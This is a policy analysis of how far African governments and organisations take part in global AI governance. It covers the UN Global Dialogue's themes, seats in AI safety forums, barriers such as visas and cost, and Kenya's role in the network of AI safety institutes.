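None of this work shows whether an AI tool improves people's lives overall. GIRAI measures governance, and the three cases are about particular harms or gaps. A health minister deciding whether to buy a diagnostic assistant, for example, needs to know whether patients will recover more often with it.

The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact's trials are meant to show which AI tools work, for whom, and whether they are worth the money. In a typical randomised trial, researchers would give a tool to some clinics by lottery and compare their patients with those at the other clinics. The lottery matters because clinics that volunteer for new software tend to be better run, and their patients might have done well without it.

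A tutoring program could raise average test scores while doing nothing for pupils who speak a minority language at home, so the trials need to include enough of those pupils to detect this. They should also record harms such as leaked data or lost jobs, which a study that measures only test scores or recovery rates would miss. The trials also need to be quick, because a two-year trial may end up assessing a model that its maker has already withdrawn. Testing a type of tool, with updates allowed during the trial, would partly solve this.

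A trial of this kind in 100 clinics could detect a modest rise in wrong diagnoses, but probably not a disastrous failure that happens once in a million consultations. To assess risks that rare, health ministries would still need the safety evaluations that Ireri and colleagues recommend.

The alliance cannot afford to trial every product on sale, so it will have to choose which ones to test, and one of its funders is Google's charitable arm. The best safeguard against bias would be to register each trial publicly before it starts and publish every result, including when a Google product does not help.

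## How do their missions match international priorities?

African AI governance organisations and the United Nations agree on most of the subjects that need attention, including safety, skills, human rights and AI's effects on society. They agree less about the cause of Africa's problems. The UN mostly describes a gap in computing power and skills that cooperation can close, while several African organisations blame the way companies and rich countries run the AI industry.

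### The Global Dialogue's themes

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, lists seven topics for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers grouped them into four themes, and the United Nations gives these titles on its website:

| Theme | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications: social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions | AI's effects in each of these areas (paragraph 4c) |
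| Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Gaps in capacity (4b); open software, data and models (4g) |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches | Making AI systems safe (4a); making countries' approaches to governance compatible (4d) |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights (4e); openness, accountability and oversight in line with international law (4f) |

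The third theme combines two different topics. Interoperability means that different countries' rules work together, so that a Kenyan company that has met the rules at home does not have to start again in Ghana. This matters a lot on a continent of small markets, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The United Nations' earlier *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* ended the theme's title with "responsible and interoperable approaches". A later version dropped "responsible" but kept the same underlying topics.

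Research ICT Africa sees interoperability as an opportunity for African governments if they take a common position and insist on the African Union's AI strategy as the reference point. Otherwise, it expects them to keep negotiating one by one with much larger powers.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and cannot make binding decisions. Its two Co-Chairs write a summary of the discussion. In *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue*, Hickock (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place for governments to make voluntary commitments and asks for a way to check whether they keep them.

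For the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, the Co-Chairs, who are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that proposed the Dialogue. The General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the Dialogue continues. The common understandings will not be binding, but diplomats often reuse agreed wording, so influencing the text may be worth some effort.

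The Dialogue's mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes some of what the African Union's Peace and Security Council discusses and possibly part of the Cape Town hub's work on peace and security. Police surveillance is not a military use, so the Dialogue could discuss it. But Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Geneva session.

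### Eight African organisations and the four themes

A simple rule gives a rough idea of how well African organisations fit these themes. A theme is primary for an organisation if its mission statement names the theme and it has published on that theme since 2025. The theme is secondary if only one of these is true, and the cell is blank if neither is. A publication counts only towards its main subject, except that the Global Center on AI Governance's index counts towards every theme it scores separately. A strategy, declaration or appeal to donors counts as a mission statement if it sets out the organisation's purpose.

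Safety is a primary focus of the Cape Town hub. The first goal in its mission, according to the UCT AI Initiative, is to develop safety frameworks that suit local conditions. The hub also grew out of the 2025 white paper by Segun and colleagues, which seems close enough to count as the hub's own publication.

The second goal, stronger institutions for detecting and reducing harm, is a form of capacity-building. The hub does not appear to have published anything mainly about capacity, so AI divides are a secondary theme. The mission does not mention human rights or AI's wider effects on society, and the white paper covers surveillance and lost jobs mainly as safety risks. Those two cells are therefore blank, although the hub's register of harms to women and girls could change that once it is public. The third goal, African influence on international policy, fits none of the themes. It concerns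 who takes part in decisions, which is supposed to be the purpose of the whole Dialogue.

The same rule gives these results for eight organisations:

| Organisation | Opportunities and implications | AI divides | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Secondary | Primary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Africa AI Council | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary | |
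| Cape Town hub | | Secondary | Primary | |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Primary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Research ICT Africa | Primary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| CIPESA | Primary | Secondary | | Primary |
| ILINA Program | | Secondary | Primary | |
| AI Safety South Africa | | Secondary | Primary | |

All eight organisations can claim some work on AI divides, but it is the primary theme only for the African Union. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* describes a communiqué with commitments to develop infrastructure, datasets, computing power and skills. Most of the others build capacity by teaching, but the rule counts publications and not students trained. The ILINA Program, which trains researchers every year, therefore gets the same mark as the Africa AI Council, which has not yet published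 a recommendation.

Human rights has the most blanks, partly because the table leaves out African rights groups such as Paradigm Initiative and the Media Foundation for West Africa. It would probably be primary for both groups, which contributed to GPD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026). Safety is primary for the hub and for the two training programmes whose donors worry about catastrophic risk.

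The rule is crude in other ways. The African Union's 2024 strategy covers all four themes, but it is too old to count as a recent publication. The Africa AI Council gets a mark for safety mainly because of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Global AI Summit on Africa. The declaration endorsed the Council and includes the aim of leading the world in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption". That aim is a much weaker commitment to safety than the Cape Town hub's, and it hardly overlaps with ILINA's work on disasters.

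Some cells are also a matter of judgement, and someone else applying the rule would probably change a few. For example, CIPESA (2026) describes its approach as rights-based, so its comments on high-risk AI in Kenya count here as human rights work, but another reader could call them safety work. The overall pattern, in which capacity appears everywhere and rights in fewer places, is more reliable than any single cell.

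### What people told the UN

The UN asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for their priorities before the Geneva session. It received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

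ITU published only part of the ranking:

- Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first.
- Most other groups put safety first.
- Two more topics ranked high: transparency, accountability and human oversight, and AI's implications for society.

ITU did not mention the remaining three topics (human rights, interoperability, and open software, data and models), so these presumably ranked lower. It gave no percentages or regional results.

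The ranking may make governments look more different from everyone else than they are. The questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, let people choose up to four of the seven topics, so a group's top priority was probably the topic chosen by the largest number of its members. If 90% of governments chose capacity-building and 85% chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments wanted both.

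There are no regional results, so other documents are needed to show whether African governments and independent organisations differ in the same way. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that includes most of Africa, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary ways to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. Safety was not among these requests, though the group did call safeguards and human oversight essential and added that poorer countries needed help to put them in place.

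This fits the national strategies that Iluobe and Selvan studied, all of which strongly emphasise development. But the statement is a compromise among more than a hundred governments, and Morocco, whose own strategy scored high on safety, might have written a different one.

The best comparison from outside government is the *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* by the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center. It discusses safety first and capacity second, which seems to match the global pattern, but its first three priorities follow the order of the UN resolution, so the order may not show which it considers more important. It also says capacity-building must "take centre stage". The people the Observatory consulted included a Ugandan data protection official and a Meta employee, so the submission does not represent only civil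 society's views.

Other independent groups put rights first. Research ICT Africa, Paradigm Initiative and the Media Foundation for West Africa signed a rights-based submission by the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026). Even that coalition asked for practical ways to finance capacity-building in poorer countries, including support for local research.

African governments and independent organisations therefore probably differ in roughly the same way as the global groups, but the gap is small because nearly everyone wants more capacity. They disagree more about what that capacity is for. The G77 wants institutions, infrastructure and skills so that countries can develop AI and use it to improve public services and farming. The African Observatory on Responsible AI also wants citizens to know enough about AI to hold companies and their own governments to account. A ministry could train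 AI engineers well without helping citizens do this.

### The India summit's themes

African organisations that work on development may find the AI summits just as welcoming as the UN. Hickock names five themes of the February 2026 summit in India, which fit the UN's themes roughly as follows:

| India summit | Closest UN theme |
|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
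| Democratising AI Resources | AI divides |
| Human Capital | AI divides |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Opportunities and implications |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Opportunities and implications |

None of the five titles mentions human rights. A group such as CIPESA could still raise them under safety or inclusion, but at the UN it can cite a whole theme and two paragraphs of a resolution on human rights. Hickock considers their inclusion one of the Dialogue's main advantages, because many other AI forums leave them out.

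The summit may have been more useful to a group that tests AI models. According to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, the summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which aim to expand the evidence on how frontier AI is used and tested in poorer countries. The Observatory wants stronger implementation of these commitments, which would help narrow the gap in testing that Ireri and colleagues describe.

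### Sovereignty

African organisations often use the words "sovereignty", "justice" and "extraction", though not always with the same meaning. None of these words appears in the UN's four themes or in the resolution behind them.

For the G77, sovereignty mostly means each state decides its own policies without outside interference. Lacina Koné, chief executive of Smart Africa, is more concerned about dependence. In 2025 he warned that more than 1,000 African start-ups relied on foreign AI models, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2025*. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* describes a related worry about "vendor lock-in", in which customers cannot easily switch suppliers. Some civil society groups want communities, rather than states or companies, to control their own data.

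The UN themes cover parts of this. A country with its own computing centre depends less on foreign suppliers, so Koné's concern fits under AI divides. Community control of data could fit there too, or under human rights. State sovereignty fits less well because it can conflict with rights. For example, a law requiring companies to keep citizens' data on local servers may protect the data from foreign companies and courts, but it could also make the data easier for local police to get.

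Africa's regional consultation shows how governments and UN bodies can blur this conflict. *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Africa (ECA), lists aims that closely follow the seven topics. But where the resolution refers to human rights, the list has "human rights and digital sovereignty", as if the two always went together. Research ICT Africa is more careful. It wants Africans to have more control over their data, but warns that states can undermine democracy when they both use AI and regulate it.

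### Justice and extraction

Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures*, its agenda for Geneva, says that fairness and responsibility are not enough and that AI governance must deal with "power, justice, sovereignty, inclusion and value distribution". Much of this could fit under the UN's first theme, AI opportunities and implications. But discussions of implications tend to start after someone has decided to use AI, while Research ICT Africa's researchers also ask whether anyone should build a particular system.

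Aneja and Gupta make a similar criticism of the Dialogue, arguing that it treats more access to AI as good in itself, and so neglects who profits and whether AI works in development projects. This seems a little harsh, since the human rights theme leaves room for people to propose bans. But it fairly describes the first two themes, whose titles refer to opportunities and bridging divides.

Extraction is even harder to match to international priorities. Critics use the term when poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour while most of the profit goes elsewhere. In its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum put "extractivism" under the first theme and asked the UN to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, which comes from environmental agreements, all countries share a problem, but those that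 did more to cause it, or are better able to fix it, should do more.

Under "bridging AI divides", a rich country might fund a computing centre in Malawi as help, whereas under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities it would do so because it owed something. On this point, some civil society groups want more from rich countries than the poorer countries' own governments requested in Geneva, where the G77 asked only for voluntary financing.

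After the session, five civil society coalitions wrote a joint account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), with recommendations under each UN theme. They put mining, energy use and poor working conditions under the first theme, data about people whom AI developers overlook under the second, taking data without consent under safety, and fair distribution of AI's value under human rights. Each recommendation is sensible, but a government could order an environmental assessment of a cobalt mine and ask companies to get consent for data without ever discussing whether its country should receive a larger share of the profits.

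### Do organisations reword their missions?

African organisations show little sign of having changed their missions to suit the Dialogue. The Cape Town hub launched in September 2025, months before the UN proposed its four themes. Research ICT Africa wrote that it wanted to shape the discussion in Geneva rather than respond to an agenda set elsewhere. Confirming that missions have not shifted would require comparing older and newer versions of many mission statements. Still, funders seem more likely to influence them than the two-day Dialogue.

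Organisations adapt what they send to the UN. The African Observatory on Responsible AI answered the question on priorities mostly in the UN's terms. When asked about other issues, it requested a separate theme on structural inequality, including monopolies, and more attention to AI's environmental harms. This is probably the best approach, because officials can easily sort the answers and the subjects missing from the UN's themes are still on record.

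Joint documents leave out more of the organisations' own demands. In July 2026 CIPESA published a statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The two coalitions demanded that governments recognise "development sovereignty" as a core principle for data that crosses borders, and called for communities to have a say in how others reuse their data. Both coalitions also helped write the Global Network Initiative's report later that month. That report repeats the sentence about communities almost word for word, but replaces the demand for sovereignty with a remark that good data governance is the basis for "AI opportunities", the words that begin the title of the UN's first theme.

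The five coalitions may have dropped the word "sovereignty" to make the text easier for diplomats to accept. Or three of them may have objected to it, perhaps because governments can use sovereignty as an excuse for censorship. Readers of the later document would not know that the other two had demanded sovereignty over data a few weeks before.

The Co-Chairs' account of Geneva is closer to what governments had asked for. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and its wider implications, persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The first includes a call to build "capacity, not access alone", much as the G77 had argued. The four areas do not include sovereignty, justice or extraction.

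Safety has no area of its own either, even though most groups outside government had ranked it first. The theme's other half, interoperability, appears under cooperation. The areas cover only the points on which the Co-Chairs saw views converging, so participants may have discussed safety at length and disagreed. Still, the ILINA Program and Research ICT Africa, which want very different things from AI governance, would both have reason to be disappointed.

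Specific requests may do better than contested words in the common understandings due after May 2027. The Observatory has asked for a global fund for computing power in poorer countries. This request fits easily under AI divides, and a government can accept or refuse it. An organisation that cares about sovereignty could ask for something equally specific, such as a standard contract that lets a ministry move its data and records to another supplier. Such a contract would make lock-in less likely even if no UN text used the word "sovereignty".

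## What limits African participation in global AI governance?

African governments and organisations need seats at the right meetings, and the means to use them, to get such requests into an international text. They have gained many more seats since 2023, mainly at the United Nations. African members are still rare in the technical bodies that work out how to test frontier AI, and few published texts contain anything that clearly came from an African member.

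### African seats, forum by forum

Several forums have a fixed membership or guest list:

| Forum | African members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 30 invited countries |
| Institute network, founded 2024 | Kenya | 10 members |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | More than 30 countries and organisations |
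| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Eight people | 40 people |
| AI for Good Global Commission, 2026 | Six to eight people | 44 people |

According to a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, the national members of the report's advisory panel come from the 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit in 2023. The invitations to a two-day meeting therefore also determined which African states would advise on a major scientific review of AI risk. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African countries at Bletchley, were also the only ones to back the ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024. Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission joined them in signing the Paris statement in 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

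In July 2025 the panel's African members were Mary Kerema of Kenya's technology ministry, Olubunmi Ajala, an adviser to Nigeria's technology minister, and Crystal Rugege, who runs Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The same three countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Their role is narrow. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and the writers had full control of the content. None of the more than 30 writers is listed with an African institution. One senior adviser, Jane Munga, used to advise the Kenyan government and now works for the Carnegie Endowment. Two African companies, Qhala and Digital Umuganda, were among the reviewers.

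Kenya has taken part in the institute network since its first meeting, in San Francisco in 2024. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said there that the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance", the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. By August 2025 Kenya was the only member without a dedicated institute, as Segun and colleagues point out. Vij and colleagues credit their section on Kiswahili to a "Kenya AISI", but this may just be a label for the Kenyans who do the network's work.

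Eight of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel are African, going by the nationalities in the UN's *Panel Members*. That 20% share is slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. The eight come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Four hold university posts outside Africa, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Working abroad need not weaken ties to the continent. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded CITADEL, the AI research centre in Burkina Faso. But all panel members serve in a personal capacity, so the African members cannot speak for African governments.

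ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 to find practical ways to increase trust in AI and access to it. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) counts eight African members. But only six people on the full list, published in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, represent African institutions: President Kagame of Rwanda (who co-chairs the commission), an African Union commissioner, ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the head of the telecoms company MTN. The total reaches eight only if it includes the Egyptian head of UNESCO and the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, who represent those bodies. By that method, Google's James Manyika, who was born in Zimbabwe, would bring the total to nine. These numbers could change, since the commission expects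 more members to join.

Every government could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and 163 sent delegations. Research ICT Africa announced that Linda Bonyo, an African civil society leader from Lawyers Hub, would serve as a thematic chair, but it is unclear how much power came with the role. The Dialogue's first Co-Chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and neither of their successors represents an African country.

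African countries are underrepresented among those that have joined international AI treaties and declarations. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) reviewed which countries had joined the main ones. They define the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. As of July 2025, none of these countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international AI treaty. Five Latin American countries had helped to draft it, but Okolo and Raji name no African country that did. They list Egypt as the only African country that had adopted the OECD's AI principles.

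A country's not having signed a declaration is weak evidence that it was excluded, though. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main declarations and initiatives on AI safety. Some governments presumably disagreed with the text or saw little point in signing.

Africa has gained the most seats in the forums that the United States, the leading AI power, likes least. In February 2026 the American delegate called the UN panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and forced a vote on the panel's members. The UN records 117 votes in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. By contrast, an American agency founded the institute network, and Britain now coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven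 forward*. NIST says the American member will use the network to advocate for US interests. Kenya has only one seat in the network, but American involvement makes that seat more valuable than a count of seats would show, at least for questions about frontier AI.

### Getting to the meeting

Governments can attend UN meetings by right, but other groups usually need accreditation. According to eTrade for all's listing, nobody could attend the Geneva meeting purely as an individual. The rule helps keep a large meeting orderly, but it would exclude independent researchers and possibly members of volunteer groups that had never registered as organisations.

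Registration closed on 25 June, eleven days before the Dialogue opened. Citizens of nearly all African countries need a visa to enter Switzerland, which applies Europe's Schengen rules, and under those rules travellers should normally apply at least 15 days before a trip. An African campaigner whose travel money arrived in the last week of June could therefore have registered on time but missed the normal deadline for a visa application.

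Even early visa applications can be refused. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in Vancouver. After the Geneva meeting, five civil society coalitions asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. Their report, published by the Global Network Initiative, does not include the number of people refused, so the size of the problem in Geneva is unknown. The UN could find out by asking registered participants who did not attend why they stayed away.

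Travel costs affect whether a delegation comes and how much it can do there. The four thematic discussions in Geneva ran two at a time, so a country or organisation that could afford to send only one person missed at least half of them. On the second day, the Dialogue also overlapped with ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society. Holding the events together saves on flights, but it mostly benefits delegations with several people.

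The institute network has met in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul, and the four AI summits took place in Britain, South Korea, France and India. In 2027 the Dialogue moves to New York and the next summit to Geneva, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Holding more meetings in Africa would shift the burden of travel from African participants to those from elsewhere. The Kigali summit in April 2025 drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries, according to Okolo and Raji, which suggests that people from other regions are willing to attend meetings in Africa.

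A government short of money can even lose its vote in the UN General Assembly, which happens if it owes at least two years' contributions. At the meeting that appointed the scientific panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had just paid enough to bring their debts below that level.

### Language and speaking time

English is less of a barrier at the UN, where Arabic and French are also official languages, than at smaller technical meetings. Britain invited three African countries to Bletchley, and English is an official language in all of them. Three countries are too few to prove a bias, but as a result, no French-, Portuguese- or Arabic-speaking African government had a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel, unless Rwanda counts as French-speaking. The UN panel's African members come from a much wider range of countries.

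Technical work often starts in English and reaches other languages later. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network adapted English test tasks and then translated them into eight languages, including Kiswahili. Two AI models helped to judge the results, but the developer of one claimed support only for English. Kenyan staff noticed the weakness because they checked the Kiswahili answers, which was extra work that an English-speaking member could skip. Okolo and Raji add that many leading AI degree courses are in English, which leaves fewer people who could do such work for a French-speaking government.

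Even fluent speakers got little time in Geneva. The programme gave governments about three and a half hours for speeches in the main hall, or about 77 seconds each if all 163 delegations had spoken. Companies, universities and civil society groups worldwide shared one hour, apart from a mixed session at the end. The five coalitions asked the UN to give civil society groups from developing countries enough speaking roles, to confirm every speaker, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also want another way to contribute for people who cannot travel or get a speaking slot.

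Written comments may matter more than a one-minute speech, because the Co-Chairs can copy a good sentence into their summary. The coalitions want online and regional consultations to continue before the New York session. These consultations cost little, and a group in Lusaka can take part without a visa.

### Access to models and restricted information

Being in the room is not enough in technical work, where a country also needs to be able to run tests. Adan and colleagues separate two kinds of power over an AI evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. They used public documents to study 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the part each of the ten members played in the network's three joint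 tests. Combining the two kinds of power gives four situations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure, at least partly | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence (Lelapa AI, a South African company) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages) |
| **Others design all or most of it** | Execution without design (the EU's AI Office) | Extractive collaboration (Kenya in the joint tests) |

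Adan and colleagues found no case in which an evaluator that controlled only the design of its test was more than partially independent. A team that designs an excellent test in Hausa but runs it on a company's free credits may have to stop when the credits expire, and may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. By contrast, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor normally cannot take it back halfway. This seems to overstate the independence that grants provide, since they also run out.

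"Extractive" is a harsh word for Kenya's position. Kenyans received credit as co-authors for their work on the exercise on AI agents. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and led the analysis. France and South Korea ran their own variations, but there is no sign that Japan or Canada did in that part of the exercise. Kenya's limited role may therefore reflect the network's division of work as much as a lack of resources. But Japan could probably repeat the tests at home, and nobody has documented that Kenya could. Only about 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power, according to Adan and colleagues.

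A seat is also supposed to give governments information. Wiaterek and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments need to take part in forums such as the network to get important information about AI risks, because others will not volunteer it. They called Africa "excluded" from the network, which was true of every African country except Kenya. The published report on the agent tests calls the two tested models A and B, so outsiders cannot tell which models they are. A ministry in Dakar that was about to buy one of them would be unable to look up its results.

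Network members have good reasons to keep some information secret. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers or let developers train their models on the test. But a government can act on a warning without seeing the test questions. The network could name a contact in each African country and tell that person when a widely used model has a serious flaw. Kenya would be the obvious member to propose this.

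### A common African position

The African Union's 55 members could be a powerful group if they asked for the same thing, but Liz Orembo argues in a piece published by Research ICT Africa that they usually do not. She writes that UNESCO, the OECD and ITU have overlapping roles in AI governance, that no body is clearly in charge, and that governments can choose the forum that suits them. Large powers can also offer individual African countries incentives to abandon a common position. She wants agreements on data, minerals, labour and infrastructure to follow existing national laws and the African Union's AI strategy.

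Including minerals is important because Africa cannot gain influence by building AI. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that the continent accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A united Africa could still gain influence by setting common conditions for the cobalt, data and cheap labour that AI companies buy.

African governments do not always vote as a bloc, even when they stand to gain. Tunisia abstained in the February vote on the UN panel, although the Group of 77 supported the panel and a fifth of the proposed members were African. Ukraine, which also abstained, objected to a Russian nominee, but the UN's account gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention. It did not affect the result.

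African governments can agree on a text of their own. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration in Kigali, according to Okolo and Raji. That was easier than agreeing on a negotiating position, because the declaration included promises of investment and required no concessions. A common position on safety would be harder to reach, because safety is a serious concern in Morocco's national strategy but hardly one in Zambia's.

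The number of forums makes coordination harder. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) lists four bodies with similar agendas that met in Geneva in the same week. A small foreign ministry may have one official to cover all four, as well as cybersecurity and telecoms.

### Follow-through at home

Some of the limits are domestic. Four AI bills that Nigeria's parliament had combined passed their second reading in December 2024, but in July 2026 Munga still described the country as developing its law. Nigeria is one of the more active countries, and slow legislation is hardly unique to Africa, but delegates whose country has only a draft law cannot speak from experience of a working one. Munga also reported that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund had yet to take off.

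Governments also have a conflict of interest when they both use and regulate AI. Kenya has the continent's only seat in the institute network, but it is one of the countries where the Global Center on AI Governance found "unacceptable-risk AI" in use. A government in that position may push hard for rules on foreign companies but say little about police surveillance.

Orembo's remedy is independent oversight, which the African Union's strategy already recommends. This would also make international promises more credible, because a domestic body could check whether the government had kept them.

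### What Okolo and Raji propose

Okolo and Raji attribute weak participation to long-standing inequality in education, internet access, money and research, which leaves most of the world using technology and rules from a few countries. Most of their evidence stops at July 2025, before the UN panel, the Dialogue and the India summit, so it makes African participation look somewhat weaker than it was by late 2026. They also focus more on counting members and signatories than on tracing what anyone achieved.

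Proposed remedies include more training for officials, local policy research centres, and regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi. Governments would pay for travel to international meetings and help write technical standards that work with slow internet connections. International forums would rotate their leadership, give regional working groups real power over decisions, publish measures of inclusion, and let countries complain when the system fails them.

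Travel money is the easiest of these proposals to justify. A few thousand dollars could send an expert to a meeting that the government would otherwise miss, and the benefit is immediate. The proposal for "AI development bonds" is less convincing because bonds have to be repaid, and research on AI policy produces no income.

Rotating leadership would help only countries that already belong to a forum. Okolo and Raji cite the G7 and G20 as models. South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, but no African country can chair the G7 because none is a member. Okolo and Raji also address most of their advice to the countries with the least power over the forums. Kenya, for example, could ask the institute network to rotate its coordinator, but Britain and the other members would have to agree.

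### Is coordination now the tighter limit?

Some Africans inside these forums are more optimistic about representation. When the UN appointed its panel, Bissyandé said the presence of "multiple voices" from Africa reflected a growing recognition that AI governance is incomplete without the Global South (AI4D, 2026). Three of the panel's eight African members lead laboratories in the AI4D network, so they already have a way to exchange information.

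Munga sees a similar opportunity in the AI for Good commission, where Africans are the largest group of policymakers. They make up five of the nine officials who represent governments or the African Union, so a lack of seats should not stop them from influencing the commission. She suggests that they agree on shared priorities and use them to set its agenda.

This view is largely right about the UN. Africa has more than its proportional share of seats on the scientific panel, and any African government can speak in the Dialogue. A joint request from 54 governments would add more than a ninth African member of the panel. But executives hold more than half of the seats on the AI for Good commission, so even a united African group would need allies there.

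Coordination would do much less for technical work on frontier AI, which is limited more by membership, equipment and information. Even if all 54 African governments agreed on a position, they still could not repeat a safety test without computers and access to the model, and 53 of them would remain outside the institute network.

A common position also carries a risk, because governments would negotiate it and might find it easiest to agree on more money and fewer restrictions on themselves. African civil society groups should therefore be cautious about endorsing one before they have seen what is in it. It would be safer to start with a short list of requests that both governments and independent groups support, such as visa help and tests in African languages.

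### What has a seat changed?

The clearest example is Kenya's work in the institute network. Kenya contributed ten of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks in the agent tests, and the report on those tests has a section on Kiswahili. Without a Kenyan member, the network might have tested no African language. The tasks and the section are modest additions to a document about methods, but readers can trace them to an African contribution.

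Kenya's influence on the network's later guidance is harder to see. In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, and institutes from Singapore, Canada and France published papers on open questions. The French paper advises evaluators on what to do when time, computing power and expertise are scarce, a problem with which Kenya probably had more experience than any other member.

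The International AI Safety Report moved away from subjects that many African organisations care about. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI. Three African advisers either did not object to the change or did not prevent it. The change may have been sensible, since Bengio and colleagues wanted to leave broader concerns to bodies such as the UN panel, where Africans have more seats. However, the United States opposed the creation of the panel that now covers these subjects.

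As members of the Group of 77, African countries may have helped get the call for capacity into the Co-Chairs' Geneva summary. But the group has many other members, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell who first proposed the idea.

The AI for Good commission has only just begun. ITU reports that at the first meeting members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, but this is too general to credit to any particular member. Kagame also co-chaired its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, whose record is not very encouraging. Over 15 years it made more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start a project to connect schools to the internet. When it ended in 2025, according to Munga, it had missed several of its main targets, and only 36% of Africans were online. Connectivity might have been even worse without the commission, but having an African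 co-chair did not guarantee results for Africa.

African delegations could make their influence much easier to judge by publishing their proposed wording before each negotiation, so that anyone could compare it with the final text. The comparison would embarrass a government whose proposals all failed, but it would also show which arguments worked and where allies came from.

### The Manchester Compact

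A good opportunity to try this will come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. South Africa and the African Union are both G20 members, so Africa has two seats. South Africa's seat is not entirely secure, since President Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite the country to the 2026 summit.

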